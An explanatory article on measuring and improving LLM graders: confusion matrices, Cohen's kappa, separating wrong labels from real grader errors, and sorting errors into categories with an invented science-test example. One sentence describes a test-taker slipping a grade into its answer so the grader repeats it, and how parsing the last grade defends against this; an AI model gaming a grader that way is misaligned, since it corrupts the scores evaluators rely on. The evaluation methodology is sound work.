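# Error taxonomies for LLM graders: sorting failures into categories and tuning prompts on a small development set

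## What an LLM grader is and how its accuracy is measured

An LLM grader, also called an LLM judge or autograder, is a large language model (LLM) that an evaluator prompts to score answers, transcripts or other outputs against stated criteria. Evaluators use LLM graders when answers are too open-ended for a simple program to check and too numerous for people to read. Many of a grader's mistakes share a cause. For instance, a grader may pass any answer that contains the right technical term, even if the rest makes no sense. An error taxonomy lists these recurring mistakes under named categories, with a count for each, so that evaluators can fix the grader's prompt.

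Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares LLM graders with code-based graders and human experts. Code-based graders, which match strings or run tests, are fast and cheap, but they reject valid answers in forms the programmer did not foresee. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. An LLM grader can handle open-ended answers in bulk, though its verdicts vary between runs and it needs to be calibrated against people. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND ran a small pilot with non-expert human graders and found that a plain grading prompt sometimes matched or beat them at less than a thousandth of the cost. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models with questions that draw answers of 100 to 400 words. According to AISI's *Early insights from developing question answer evaluations for frontier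 AI*, automated grading makes these question sets the broadest and fastest tool it has.

When one model grades another, "the grader is the measurement instrument" (AISI, *Scoring Policy*). Anyone interpreting its scores therefore needs to know its error first.

### The parts of a grading prompt

Some parts of a grading prompt stay fixed for a whole test and others change with each answer. In the prompts that Dev and colleagues used, the instruction and the scoring scale were fixed, while the question and the response were slots to fill. Here is a short invented prompt for marking a school science test:

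> Task: Mark the student's answer below as PASS or FAIL.
>
> Criteria: Pass an answer that gives the same cause as the reference answer, in any wording. Fail an answer that leaves the cause out or gives a wrong one. Ignore spelling.
>
> Example: Question: Why do we see lightning before we hear thunder? Answer: "Because the lightning comes first." Reasoning: The flash and the sound start together. The answer does not mention that light travels faster. Verdict: FAIL
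>
> Question: Why does a metal spoon feel colder than a wooden spoon in the same room?
>
> Reference answer: Metal carries heat away from the hand faster than wood does.
>
> Student's answer: {answer}
>
> Output: Give your reasoning in two sentences, then end with one line, "Verdict: PASS" or "Verdict: FAIL".

The grading criteria are the written rules for what earns or loses credit. They matter most, and Anthropic warns that vague criteria produce inconsistent judgments. The lightning item is a chain-of-thought example, meaning a graded example that shows the reasoning behind its score.

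A reference answer is optional. The prompt template in AISI's *Model Grading*, part of the documentation for its testing software Inspect, has a slot for a criterion specific to each question, such as "The answer should name Paris as the capital of France". For a behaviour like sycophancy, where a model flatters a user's mistaken belief, there is often no right answer, so the evaluator writes the rule into the prompt's fixed text instead.

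A program uses the output line to find the verdict in the grader's reply. Inspect takes the last grade in the reply, so that if a test-taker slips a grade into an answer and the grader repeats it, that grade does not count. If Inspect finds no readable grade, it leaves the item unscored rather than counting it against the test-taker. AISI also recommends setting the model's temperature (the randomness of its output) to zero where possible, since grades for borderline answers can otherwise change from run to run. Some variation may remain even at zero.

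Working prompts vary widely in length. The one in *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) contains little more than a question, the accepted answers, the response and an instruction to reply with a single word. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) gives a much longer one, with a role for the model, a definition of each score, steps to follow and rules for edge cases. The examples in a prompt from the practitioners' guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* are critiques that a domain expert wrote while judging real outputs.

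### Reference labels and the confusion matrix

An evaluator measures a grader's accuracy by comparing its scores with reference labels, which are scores for the same answers from a trusted source, usually human experts. Experts also mislabel some items, and the measured accuracy can change a lot depending on the standard chosen. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a grader that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

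Consider an invented example. Experts have marked 400 short answers from the science test, passing 240 and failing 160. A grader with the prompt above marks the same 400. It passes 33 answers that the experts failed, and these are false passes. It fails 15 that the experts passed, and these are false fails. For now, take every expert label as correct. A table of the four possible outcomes is called a confusion matrix:

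| Invented example | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts pass | 225 | 15 (false fails) | 240 |
| Experts fail | 33 (false passes) | 127 | 160 |
| Total | 258 | 142 | 400 |

Grader and experts agree on 225 + 127 = 352 answers, so raw agreement is 352/400 = 0.88.

### Agreement corrected for chance

That 0.88 looks better than it is. A useless grader that passed every answer would still agree with the experts on 240 of the 400, or 60%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

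κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement comes from the totals in the table. The experts pass 60% of answers and the grader passes 64.5%. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass an answer with probability 0.60 × 0.645 = 0.387 and both would fail it with probability 0.40 × 0.355 = 0.142. The sum is 0.529, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.529) / (1 − 0.529), or about 0.745. This puts the hypothetical grader roughly three quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement, while the grader that passes everything scores zero. Scott's pi calculates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled pass rate instead of their separate ones, and here it is also 0.745.

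Correcting for chance agreement can greatly lower the scores of real graders. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges, partly on 350 items from JudgeBench, a benchmark with labels for objective correctness. GPT-5.4 agreed with 81.2% of the labels, for a kappa of 0.606. Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of only 0.283, although its 66.4% agreement might suggest a mediocre but usable grader. The gap between agreement and kappa narrows as agreement approaches 100%. Claude Opus 4.6, at 95.6% agreement, had a kappa of 0.875.

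No kappa threshold suits every purpose. The textbook bands, such as 0.61 to 0.80 (often called "substantial"), rest on little more than their inventors' opinion. Agreement between two human raters on the same items is a better benchmark, because it shows how much room the task leaves for disagreement.

Many graders give marks on a scale, and there ordinary kappa is too blunt, since it treats a 4 in place of a 5 as no better than a 1 in place of a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa squares the distance between the two scores, so that a miss by two levels costs four times as much as a miss by one:

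weighted κ = 1 − (mean squared gap observed) / (mean squared gap expected by chance)

Fang and colleagues give a small real example of the difference. A model and human experts rated how specific students' study goals were in ten conversations, on a scale from 0 to 2. Their ratings matched on three, and the model's were one level too high on the other seven. Ordinary kappa is about −0.03, slightly worse than chance. The mean squared gap is 0.7, against 1.1 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 0.36. The correlation is higher, at 0.69, but it is the most misleading of the three measures. As *Judge's Verdict* (2025) points out, a grader can correlate perfectly with human scores while being consistently too harsh or too lenient.

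Weighted and unweighted agreement figures are not comparable. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), two human annotators coded the same 100 observations and reached 76% agreement, with an unweighted kappa of 0.557 and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.806. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge matched the experts' consensus on a five-level score 66.7% of the time, but its weighted kappa was 0.84, within the range of 0.74 to 0.90 between pairs of experts.

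### Why two error rates are better than one agreement figure

The hypothetical grader's 88% agreement and kappa of 0.745 don't show whether it makes more false passes or more false fails. If the two error counts were swapped, giving 15 false passes and 33 false fails, agreement would still be 88% and kappa would rise only to 0.755. The difference matters for fixing the grader, because false passes call for stricter criteria and false fails for more lenient ones.

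Dividing each kind of error by the number of answers that could have produced it solves this problem. The grader passed 33 of the 160 wrong answers, a false-pass rate of 20.6%, and failed 15 of the 240 right answers, a false-fail rate of 6.3%. The high false-pass rate is hard to see in the 88% accuracy because most of the answers are right, and the grader is good at grading those.

The rates also make it possible to predict what happens on other batches. Suppose the invented grader keeps both rates and marks a weak class and a strong one:

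| Experts pass (invented) | Grader passes | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 35% | 82% | 0.57 |
| 60% | 64.5% | 88% | 0.745 |
| 90% | 86% | 92% | 0.63 |

The grader is the same in every row, but agreement and kappa both change with the mix of answers, and not even in step. The pass rate is too high for the weak class and too low for the strong one, so a true difference of 70 points between them shrinks to about 51. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this pattern in general and give a correction that uses both rates:

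true pass rate = (grader's pass rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

For the weak class, the calculation is (0.3525 − 0.20625) / 0.73125, which gives the true 20%. Raw agreement alone doesn't allow this correction. Thakur and colleagues had thirteen judge models mark nine other models' answers to 400 trivia questions. They found that some judges with over 90% agreement still gave overall scores more than 10 points away from the human ones.

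The rates are estimates. With 160 failed answers, a measured false-pass rate of 20.6% is compatible with a true rate of about 15% to 27%, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing such intervals. The rates also don't always carry over from one batch to another. One small judge in the trivia experiment overrated some models and underrated others, so the labelled sample should resemble the answers the grader will mark.

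### Development, selection and test sets

All these figures describe a fixed prompt. Once an evaluator changes the prompt in response to particular errors, the answers that led to those changes are no longer a fair test of it. The remedy is to split the labelled cases into three sets. The evaluator looks at the development set while editing the prompt and uses the selection set only to choose between finished versions. The test set plays no part in editing or choosing, and the evaluator scores it once, at the end.

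Choosing a prompt needs its own set of labelled data, even though nobody reads the individual cases. Fang and colleagues explain that equally accurate prompts will still score slightly differently on a finite sample, and the winner is likely to be the one the sample happened to favour, so its score is too high. They suggest using 10–20% of the labelled data for exploring prompts, 40–60% for selecting one and 20–30% for the final evaluation, with no edits once the selection scores are known.

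Their exploration portion is everything the researcher may read. The development set in the method described here is much smaller, with one case for each category of error, so overfitting (a gain on the tuning cases that does not carry over to new ones) is an obvious worry. In the invented example, the evaluator will read the 48 disagreements and draw the development set from them. The selection and test sets must then come from answers outside the 400, with their own expert labels.

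### The method in five steps

1. Collect the cases where the grader and the reference labels disagree, and set aside those where the label is at fault.
2. Sort the remaining errors into categories that seem to share a cause, and count the errors in each.
3. Pick one representative case per category. Together these cases form the development set.
4. Edit the prompt, by rewriting criteria or adding worked examples, until the grader scores those cases correctly for the right reasons.
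5. Check the result on unseen cases, using the selection set to choose between versions and the test set to measure the one chosen.

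## Which disagreements are the grader's errors

The evaluator in the invented example has 48 disagreements to read, 33 false passes and 15 false fails. So far every expert label has counted as correct, so every disagreement has counted as the grader's error. In practice some disagreements have other causes, and rewriting the prompt to remove those disagreements can make the grader worse.

A grader error is a disagreement with the reference label that meets four conditions: the label is right, the criteria support only that label, the grader's inputs contain the evidence needed to reach it, and the grader gives the wrong verdict consistently across repeated runs. Each condition rules out a different source of disagreement and has its own test.

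| Other source | Test | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong reference label | An expert relabels the answer blind, seeing neither the label nor the verdict | Correct the label |
| Criteria with two readings | A second expert applies the same written criteria | Settle the rule, then relabel every answer it affects |
| Evidence the grader never saw | Someone tries to reach the label from the grader's inputs alone | Add the evidence, or stop grading that property |
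| Run-to-run variation | The evaluator reruns the unchanged grader | Take a majority vote over several runs |

"The grader" here means the model together with its prompt. If the experts all follow a rule that the prompt leaves out, the resulting mistakes are still grader errors, and they are usually easy to fix. In the study-goal ratings in Fang and colleagues, for example, the model gave a goal the top score for specificity because it was "specific, measurable, and actionable". The experts' rubric covered only the first of those, and four annotators had agreed closely when using it. The model made the error because the prompt defined this clear standard in too little detail.

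*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a similar sorting step at Meta, where LLM graders check customer-service conversations. Reviewers trace each disagreement to one of three causes. A label error leads to a correction for the human rater, an ambiguous specification leads to a new guideline, and only a judge error leads to work on the grader.

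### Wrong labels

The share of disagreements that come from bad labels varies widely between datasets. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) compared two graders, JEV and GPT-6, partly on 240 items from HaluEval, a benchmark for judging whether a given passage supports an answer. Both graders contradicted the benchmark's label on 26 items. A human annotator relabelled these without seeing the original labels or the graders' verdicts, and one of the authors settled the doubtful ones. The final labels matched the graders' verdicts on 24 of the 26. Under the corrected labels, GPT-6's accuracy rose from 86.7% to 98.3% and JEV's from 87.5% to 95.8%, which put GPT-6 ahead of JEV.

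Both graders contradicted the JudgeBench label on 15 of 350 items, but the human decision favoured the graders on only one of these and the benchmark on four. The other ten had no clear winner, mostly because both responses being compared were acceptable. An evaluator who had learned from HaluEval to blame the labels would have been wrong to do so on JudgeBench.

Li and colleagues also mixed in 20 items that both graders had got right. These controls kept the annotator from assuming that every item was in dispute and gave a rough check on the labels nobody had questioned. The annotator confirmed 18 of the 20 labels and left two undecided.

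### Criteria with two readings

When two experts disagree, one may have made a mistake, or the criteria may allow both answers. Asking each for a reason usually shows which. For *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, a 2026 study of chat-based exams, Challen and Zilles independently graded ten transcripts on a four-level scale. They agreed on six and were two levels apart on one. They disagreed partly because one averaged the exam's sections while the other followed the stated policy of using the weakest section. Recomputing the grades under a single rule halved their disagreement.

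A stronger model is a poor substitute for the second expert here. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a panel of LLM judges disagreed with the human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs. When GPT-5.5, a stronger model than any of the judges, re-graded 40 of the disputed proofs blind, it agreed with the human only slightly more often than with the judges. Some disputes were about questions such as whether a contestant at the International Mathematical Olympiad may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Greater mathematical ability doesn't settle such questions, because someone has to decide what the competition allows.

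When experts really disagree, more labels measure the disagreement but don't remove it. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates the uncertainty this disagreement causes from the part of the judge's uncertainty that more labels can reduce. For the same number of expert labels, choosing items by the reducible part removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. The statistical model that separates the two may be unnecessary, though, since sending experts the items with the fewest labels worked as well on the same dataset.

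One expert's reading can also change over time. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners grade a model's output while building automatic checks for it. Most were checking names and other entities the model had extracted from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the output, but had to grade some of it to work out what those criteria were, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

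The drift took two forms. Some participants saw a new type of bad output and wanted to add a criterion for it, while others reinterpreted an existing one. Two of the latter at first failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Several went back to change earlier grades, but one twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

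Nine people on a short exercise can't show how common this is among trained markers with a settled rubric, but labels from the start and end of a batch may follow different rules. A grader that applies the final rule perfectly will then disagree with the early labels. An expert can check for this by re-marking some of the first answers at the end, without looking at the original marks.

### Evidence the grader never saw

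Sometimes the label is right and the criteria are clear, but the grader lacks the information needed to apply them. Luo and Gao give the example of a shop's chat agent promising delivery in three days. Whether the promise is correct depends on the shop's shipping policy, so a grader without that policy cannot reliably judge it.

*AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders of computer code at Meta were missing evidence. An AI agent had written patches (proposed changes to a program), and hidden tests determined whether each patch passed. The grader saw only the patch's title, summary and code. The researchers gave a second model the same inputs plus the test outcome, and asked it to justify the outcome using only the grader's inputs or to abstain. They call this second model an informed teacher because its explanations then guide an automatic rewrite of the grader's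 prompt.

The teacher abstained on 12 of the 13 failing patches and on none of the 72 passing ones. Each time, its reason was that the code looked correct and the failure appeared only in the hidden tests.

The researchers then checked whether people could do better than the teacher. Two teams of engineers reviewed 56 patches, spending about five minutes on each, without knowing the outcome or what the teacher had done. Of the 25 failures on which the teacher had abstained, one team called only 2 incorrect and the other only 3, which is consistent with the teacher's abstentions.

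However, the engineers also missed 10 of the 11 failures that the teacher *had* explained. For those, the teacher had named specific defects, and four of the five claims that a program could check were true, so the engineers overlooked some of the evidence. A reviewer's failure to reach the label in five minutes is therefore a reason to suspect that evidence is missing, but not proof. The teacher's perfect record on passes is also weak evidence, because a model that already knows a patch passed can easily justify the pass if the patch looks fine. The engineers, who didn't know which patches had passed, called only 12 and 9 of 20 passes correct.

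Even so, the experiment suggests a limit to prompt editing. Suppose ten patches look equally sound, but three fail hidden tests. A grader that can't tell them apart does best by passing all ten, and gets seven right. An evaluator could still find wording that makes the grader fail those three by penalizing some incidental feature they share, such as a short summary. The edited prompt would then score ten out of ten on these patches but fail good patches with short summaries in the next batch. Only new evidence, such as test results or a known correct patch, can really help.

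### Using abstention to find bad labels

The teacher's abstentions might also expose wrong labels. To test this, Shahidi and colleagues took 185 code changes, each labeled by whether the team had merged or abandoned it, and flipped about a quarter of the labels at random. The teacher set aside 13 of the 24 merged changes that were now falsely labeled "abandoned", compared with 16 of the 73 that the team really had abandoned. The share of wrong labels among the remaining changes fell from 24.9% to 20.4%, whereas dropping the same number at random would have left it at 24.9%.

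That gain is modest, and it came almost entirely from merged changes falsely labeled "abandoned." The teacher kept 19 of the 22 abandoned changes falsely labeled "merged." The method can therefore catch a wrong label behind a grader's apparent false pass, where experts failed a good answer. It will rarely catch one behind an apparent false fail, where they passed a bad one, because the model tends to write something favorable about any answer labeled as passed.

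The method also depends on defects being visible. In a second trial, on patches with hidden tests, the teacher set aside 20 of 27 genuine failures along with 19 of 21 false ones. Wrong labels fell from 25.2% to 14.0%, but throwing out every "fail" label would have done equally well.

Unaltered labels gave more encouraging results. Across 512 code changes, the teacher abstained on 60% of those that the team had abandoned after review and on 5.5% of those merged. Where reviewers had written down why they abandoned a change, they cited a problem visible in the code for 13 of the 19 changes that the teacher explained and 14 of the 38 on which it abstained. The rest were abandoned for reasons such as being duplicates or being replaced by newer work, so their labels accurately record what happened but don't measure the quality of the code.

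### Verdicts that change between runs

In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' responses to each of 50 prompts ten times at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 prompts. On the other ten prompts, about a third of all pairs of runs disagreed. Consistency also differs between models. On JudgeBench, Norman and colleagues found that a single run matched the model's own majority verdict on 98.6% of items for Claude Opus 4.6 and 91.9% for GLM-5.

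Overall scores hide most of a grader's inconsistency between runs, because verdicts that change in opposite directions cancel out. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that rerunning the unchanged judge of the Arena-Hard benchmark changed the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts.

An unstable verdict is a defect in the grader, but the definition of grader error leaves it out because it can't be used to tell whether a prompt edit worked. If the grader gets an answer wrong on half of all runs, a useless edit will appear to fix it half of the time. Such a case would mislead anyone who put it in a development set with only one case per category. Repeated runs can identify these cases, though two or three may not be enough. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), recovering the majority verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability took 11 runs on average.

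Evaluators should not report a score after rerunning only the disagreements. The rerun will correct some wrong verdicts by chance, but it misses the right verdicts that would have changed to wrong if they had been rerun too. Accuracy figures should therefore include unstable verdicts, even though the taxonomy leaves them out.

### When the grading procedure is at fault

Two gradings can also differ because the evaluator set them up differently, which is easy to mistake for a difference between models. In Challen and Zilles's chat-based exams, one AI agent interviewed the student while a second, running on GPT-5.2, updated the grades after every message. Students were supposed to get full credit only for what they volunteered, and less for what the interviewer had to prompt them to say.

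After the course, Claude Fable 5 re-graded the finished transcripts blind. Its grades matched the originals on only 35% of the 40 exams that had an original grade, and it gave the top grade twice, compared with 20 times in the live grading. GPT-5.2, the model that had done the live grading, also matched the original grades only about a third of the time when it re-graded the transcripts the same way, so harsher marking by Claude alone probably doesn't explain the mismatch. The two re-gradings matched each other on 65% of exams and were within one level on 39 of the 40.

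So the difference came from whether the grader scored each message or read the whole conversation at the end. The authors then built a simulated student who knew everything but offered only one fact per question. The live system gave this student the top grade, though under their rules it deserved the second-highest at most. The hidden grader had been including terms from the reference answer in its instructions to the interviewer. The interviewer passed these terms on to the student, who then got credit for them.

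The simulated student is stronger evidence of grader error than the re-grading, because its correct grade was known in advance. By the definition above, these disagreements are grader errors if the live grade is wrong every time, but better wording in the criteria may not fix them. The plan is to take the official grade from a second reading of the full transcript. Running the same model under a different procedure is an easy check to make before editing anything.

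### When to change a label

Correcting a wrong label is legitimate, but correcting only the labels that differ from the grader's will always raise its measured agreement, because every change turns a disagreement into an agreement. In the invented example, if a careless reviewer settled the 48 disagreements by tossing a coin, about 24 labels would change to match the grader's. Agreement would rise from 88% to 94%, even though a coin toss gives no information about which labels were wrong.

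Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution, which means retesting only the patients on whom two tests disagree and counting the new result as the truth. The US FDA's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* emphasizes its problems.

Showing reviewers the grader's reasoning makes matters worse, because a fluent argument can persuade someone who would have decided differently alone. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two reviewers saw the original label and two models' explanations while re-examining disputed labels. If they still disagreed after discussion, a majority of five votes decided, and two of those votes came from the models under evaluation. Some of the corrections were surely right, but the procedure can't show which. In Luo and Gao's compromise, the first human reviewer works blind, and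 a more experienced reviewer sees both verdicts and the grader's reasons only if the first reviewer and the grader disagree.

Criteria drift makes it harder to decide which disagreements are the grader's errors, because a changed standard can be a real improvement. The practitioners who relaxed their proper-noun rule may have realised that the strict version was pointless, or they may have got used to mediocre output. A fair test is whether they can defend the new rule without mentioning what the model tends to do. If they can, they should apply it to every label it affects, including those the grader already matched, which will turn some agreements into disagreements. Fang and colleagues also recommend keeping the original label beside the revised one, with the reason for the change, so that others can check the revision.

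### From 48 disagreements to 36 grader errors

In the invented example, the evaluator mixes the 48 disputed answers with 48 undisputed ones and gives all 96 to two new experts. The experts get the same material as the grader: the question, the reference answer, the student's answer and the written criteria. They don't see the original labels or the grader's verdicts.

Both experts reject the original label on 6 of the disputed answers and confirm it on the other 42. They also confirm all 48 undisputed labels. This covers three of the four tests, because the experts never disagreed over a criterion and reached every label using only the grader's inputs. Results would seldom be this clear for essays or long transcripts.

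The evaluator then runs the unchanged grader eleven more times on each of the 42 answers. The grader is wrong at least ten times on 36 of them. It is right between three and eight times on each of the other 6, so the evaluator sets those aside as unstable.

| Invented example | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| Disagreements with the expert labels | 48 |
| Label mistakes | 6 |
| Unstable verdicts | 6 |
| Grader errors | 36 |

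With the six labels corrected, the grader would agree with the experts on 358 of the 400 answers, or 89.5%. The evaluator should not advertise that figure, because the experts rechecked only 48 of the 352 undisputed labels. They found no mistakes in those 48, but the full 352 could still include about 20. On each of those, the grader would have made the same mistake as the original marker.

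## Building error categories from observed failures

The evaluator in the invented example now has 36 grader errors. Fixing them one by one could take 36 edits, many for the same mistake, so it is better to first group the errors into categories by cause.

Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, advises building the taxonomy from human review of real cases, because a list written in advance, whether by an evaluator or a model, tends to include mistakes that the grader never makes and omit mistakes that nobody foresaw. The usual procedure comes from grounded theory, a method that sociologists developed in the 1960s for finding patterns in interviews and field notes. It begins with open coding and axial coding, where "coding" means attaching labels to text. A grader's taxonomy doesn't need the further step, selective coding, which ties the categories into one overall account.

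### Open coding: a note on each failure

In open coding, the evaluator reads the errors one at a time, along with the grader's reasoning, and writes a short note on what went wrong. There is no list to choose from yet. Three of the invented cases might produce these notes:

| Student's answer (invented) | Experts | Grader | Evaluator's note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Metal is a good conductor, so the cold goes into your hand." | Fail | Pass: "The answer identifies conduction." | Credits the word "conductor", though the student has the heat going the wrong way |
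| "The metal one takes the warmth out of your fingers quicker." | Pass | Fail: "The answer does not mention heat transfer." | Misses the right cause because it is in everyday words |
| "It fizzed and there were bubbles." (The question asks for two signs of a chemical reaction.) | Fail | Pass: "The answer gives two signs." | Counts the same sign twice |

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, recommend that beginners note only the first failure in each case, because an early mistake often causes later ones. For example, a grader might misread "it" in a student's answer as the hand instead of the spoon, then find the wrong cause in the answer, and then fail the answer for not matching the reference. Noting all three errors would count one mistake three times. However, a second, independent mistake in grading the same answer goes unrecorded until the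 evaluator has fixed the first.

hamel.dev's *AI Evals* suggests that reviewers describe each failure first and leave its cause until later, since reviewers who do this write better notes and get through more data. A grader's reasoning already shows part of the cause. A good note records where that reasoning departs from correct marking and leaves out theories such as "the model is biased towards jargon".

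The grader's reasoning can mislead the reader, though. For *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), a researcher checked 60 passages for each label a model had assigned. The researcher judged each passage against the label's definition alone, and used the model's reasoning only to locate and classify mistakes. Even with this rule, a reader may adopt the model's view of the passage. In the invented example, the experts settled every label before anyone looked at the reasoning, so a persuasive argument can distort the error category but not the label.

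The grader's reasoning may also have little to do with its verdict. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026) reviews earlier experiments which found that models can write plausible reasoning with no causal connection to their answers. The evaluator can test a suspected cause by changing the student's answer and running the grader again. If the grader fails "Metal lets the cold go into your hand" after passing the version with "conductor", the word probably caused the pass. If it passes both, the evaluator needs to reconsider the note about the cause.

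It also matters who writes the notes. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists ask an LLM system 68 questions about their own papers and comment on its answers. The scientists and the system's developer then coded the comments separately, producing 49 different codes. Only 20 were shared, while 15 came from the scientists alone and 14 from the developer alone. For an answer about testing a microphone array, the developer noted missing detail, while the expert saw that the answer gave the tests in the wrong order. Husain and Shankar prefer to give one domain expert the final say, which keeps the notes consistent. For a science test that person should be a teacher, but whoever maintains the prompt may well notice things the teacher misses.

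### Axial coding: from notes to definitions

Axial coding turns the notes into categories. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) describes it as linking labels across documents, for example by cause, condition or consequence. Martin-Boyle and colleagues spent three two-hour meetings reducing their 49 codes to seven categories. They dropped the code "misleading" because almost any error can mislead a reader, so the code describes a consequence of errors rather than a type of error. "Too generous" would be a poor category for grader errors for the same reason.

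All seven categories reappeared when ten other scientists commented freely on answers about their own papers. That is encouraging, but the same research team coded the new comments and already knew the categories.

Deciding which notes belong together takes some rules. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, used three in a study of failures in AI agents:

- Merge labels that describe the same mechanism in different words.
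- Split failures that look alike but differ in their cause, their warning signs or their remedy.
- Keep a category only if it helps with diagnosis or repair.

Under these rules, "credits the word 'conductor'" and "credits 'evaporation' though the student describes melting" belong in the same category, because the grader makes the same mistake on different topics.

Each category then needs a definition that a second person could apply without asking what its inventor meant. A name like "keyword matching" is too vague, since matching a keyword is sometimes the right thing to do. Li, Bahsoon and Chen gave every category a definition, an example and a note on its boundaries. The invented category could read:

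> "Credit for a keyword" covers cases where the grader passes an answer because it contains a term from the reference answer, even though the answer never gives the correct explanation. If the answer gives the correct explanation and later contradicts it, the error belongs under "later contradiction ignored".

After writing the definitions, the evaluator rereads all the cases, including those read before the category existed. A list of error types helps people notice errors. Only one of the ten scientists spotted invented citation details unaided, but several more found some once they had a list to check. However, hamel.dev warns that reviewers with a checklist overlook problems outside it, which is a good reason to write free notes first and use the list only on the second pass.

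### Sorting by direction, remedy or cause

Sorting by direction is the quickest option, because it needs only the label and the verdict. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark of how well models remember facts about a user, checked two LLM judges by hand. Among the errors that changed whether an answer counted as correct, the judge POLLUX was too harsh in 63.8% and DeepSeek-R1 too generous in 76.6%. These figures show whether each judge's totals are too low or too high, but not which sentence of the prompt to rewrite. Finding that sentence requires a closer look at the errors. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of Korean legal questions, found that its judge's false fails occurred mostly where the official answer was short, because the judge penalised extra detail that the official answer lacked.

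Sorting by remedy groups errors that the same change should fix. *Parthenon Law* (2026) divides errors by legal AI agents into ten classes and assigns each class to the part of the system that should prevent it. For instance, a running record of numbers and deadlines should prevent missing dates and amounts. A keyword-matching program sorted the roughly 15,000 failures and put 24.5% of them under "Other". A better program might shrink that share, but the evaluator would still need to know the cause of an error before choosing the remedy.

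It helps to check early whether the prompt is causing the failures. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026) found that most disagreements arose because the model misread the handwriting, and relatively few because it misapplied the rubric, so better scans would probably have helped more than better criteria.

Sorting failures by cause is the most useful for editing a prompt, but also the hardest to do consistently. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something a coding agent had done. They recorded each episode's symptom and cause separately. In a sample of 100 episodes, two researchers chose the same symptoms 79% of the time and the same causes 65% of the time. A model's labels matched the researchers' agreed labels for 84% of symptoms and 72% of causes.

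The extra effort is worthwhile because one symptom can have several causes. In 44% of the cases where an agent misread what a developer wanted, the developer had left out something important. Clearer requests would help with those cases, but not necessarily with the rest. Li, Bahsoon and Chen give the example of a tool that an agent repeatedly fails to use. If the agent is ignoring the error messages, it needs a limit on retries. If the tool's provider has changed how the tool works, the agent's request may be valid, and someone has to update the connection.

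A similar problem arises in the invented example. Suppose the evaluator's first draft has a category called "passes a wrong answer that uses the right term", with 16 errors. One of the 16 is this answer to the spoon question:

> "Metal takes heat out of your hand faster than wood. Actually no heat moves, the metal is just colder than the room."

The experts failed this answer because its second sentence retracts the explanation in the first. In 14 of the 16 cases, the grader's reasoning only cites a scientific term. Here, the grader correctly identified the explanation in the first sentence but ignored the second. A rule that a term alone earns no credit could fix the 14, but not this case, because the answer does contain the explanation. One other answer in the group has the same problem, so the evaluator splits the group into two, one of 14 errors and one of 2.

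### The 36 errors in six categories

The evaluator sorts by cause, then records the direction and the likely place for a fix beside each category:

| Category (invented example) | What the grader does | Direction | Likely place for a fix | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit for a keyword | Passes an answer for containing the right term, without the right explanation | False pass | Criteria | 14 |
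| Missed paraphrase | Fails a correct explanation in everyday words | False fail | Worked examples | 9 |
| Evidence counted twice | Counts one piece of evidence, worded in two ways, as two | False pass | Criteria | 6 |
| Valid alternative method rejected | Fails a correct method because the reference answer uses another | False fail | Criteria | 4 |
| Later contradiction ignored | Credits a correct statement that the student later takes back | False pass | Criteria | 2 |
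| Wrong total | Lists the correct points, then miscounts them | False pass | A program that does the counting | 1 |
| Total | | | | 36 |

The grader missed the nine paraphrases even though the prompt already tells it to accept the right cause "in any wording". Since it fails to apply a rule it already has, a worked example looks more promising than another sentence of instructions.

The counts help to decide what to fix first, but they are rough. Keyword errors make up 39% of this sample, but their long-run share of the grader's errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 55%. Another 400 answers could easily reverse the order of the categories with six and four errors. The number of different questions in each category also matters. If all six cases of double-counted evidence came from one question, the fault might lie in that question's reference answer.

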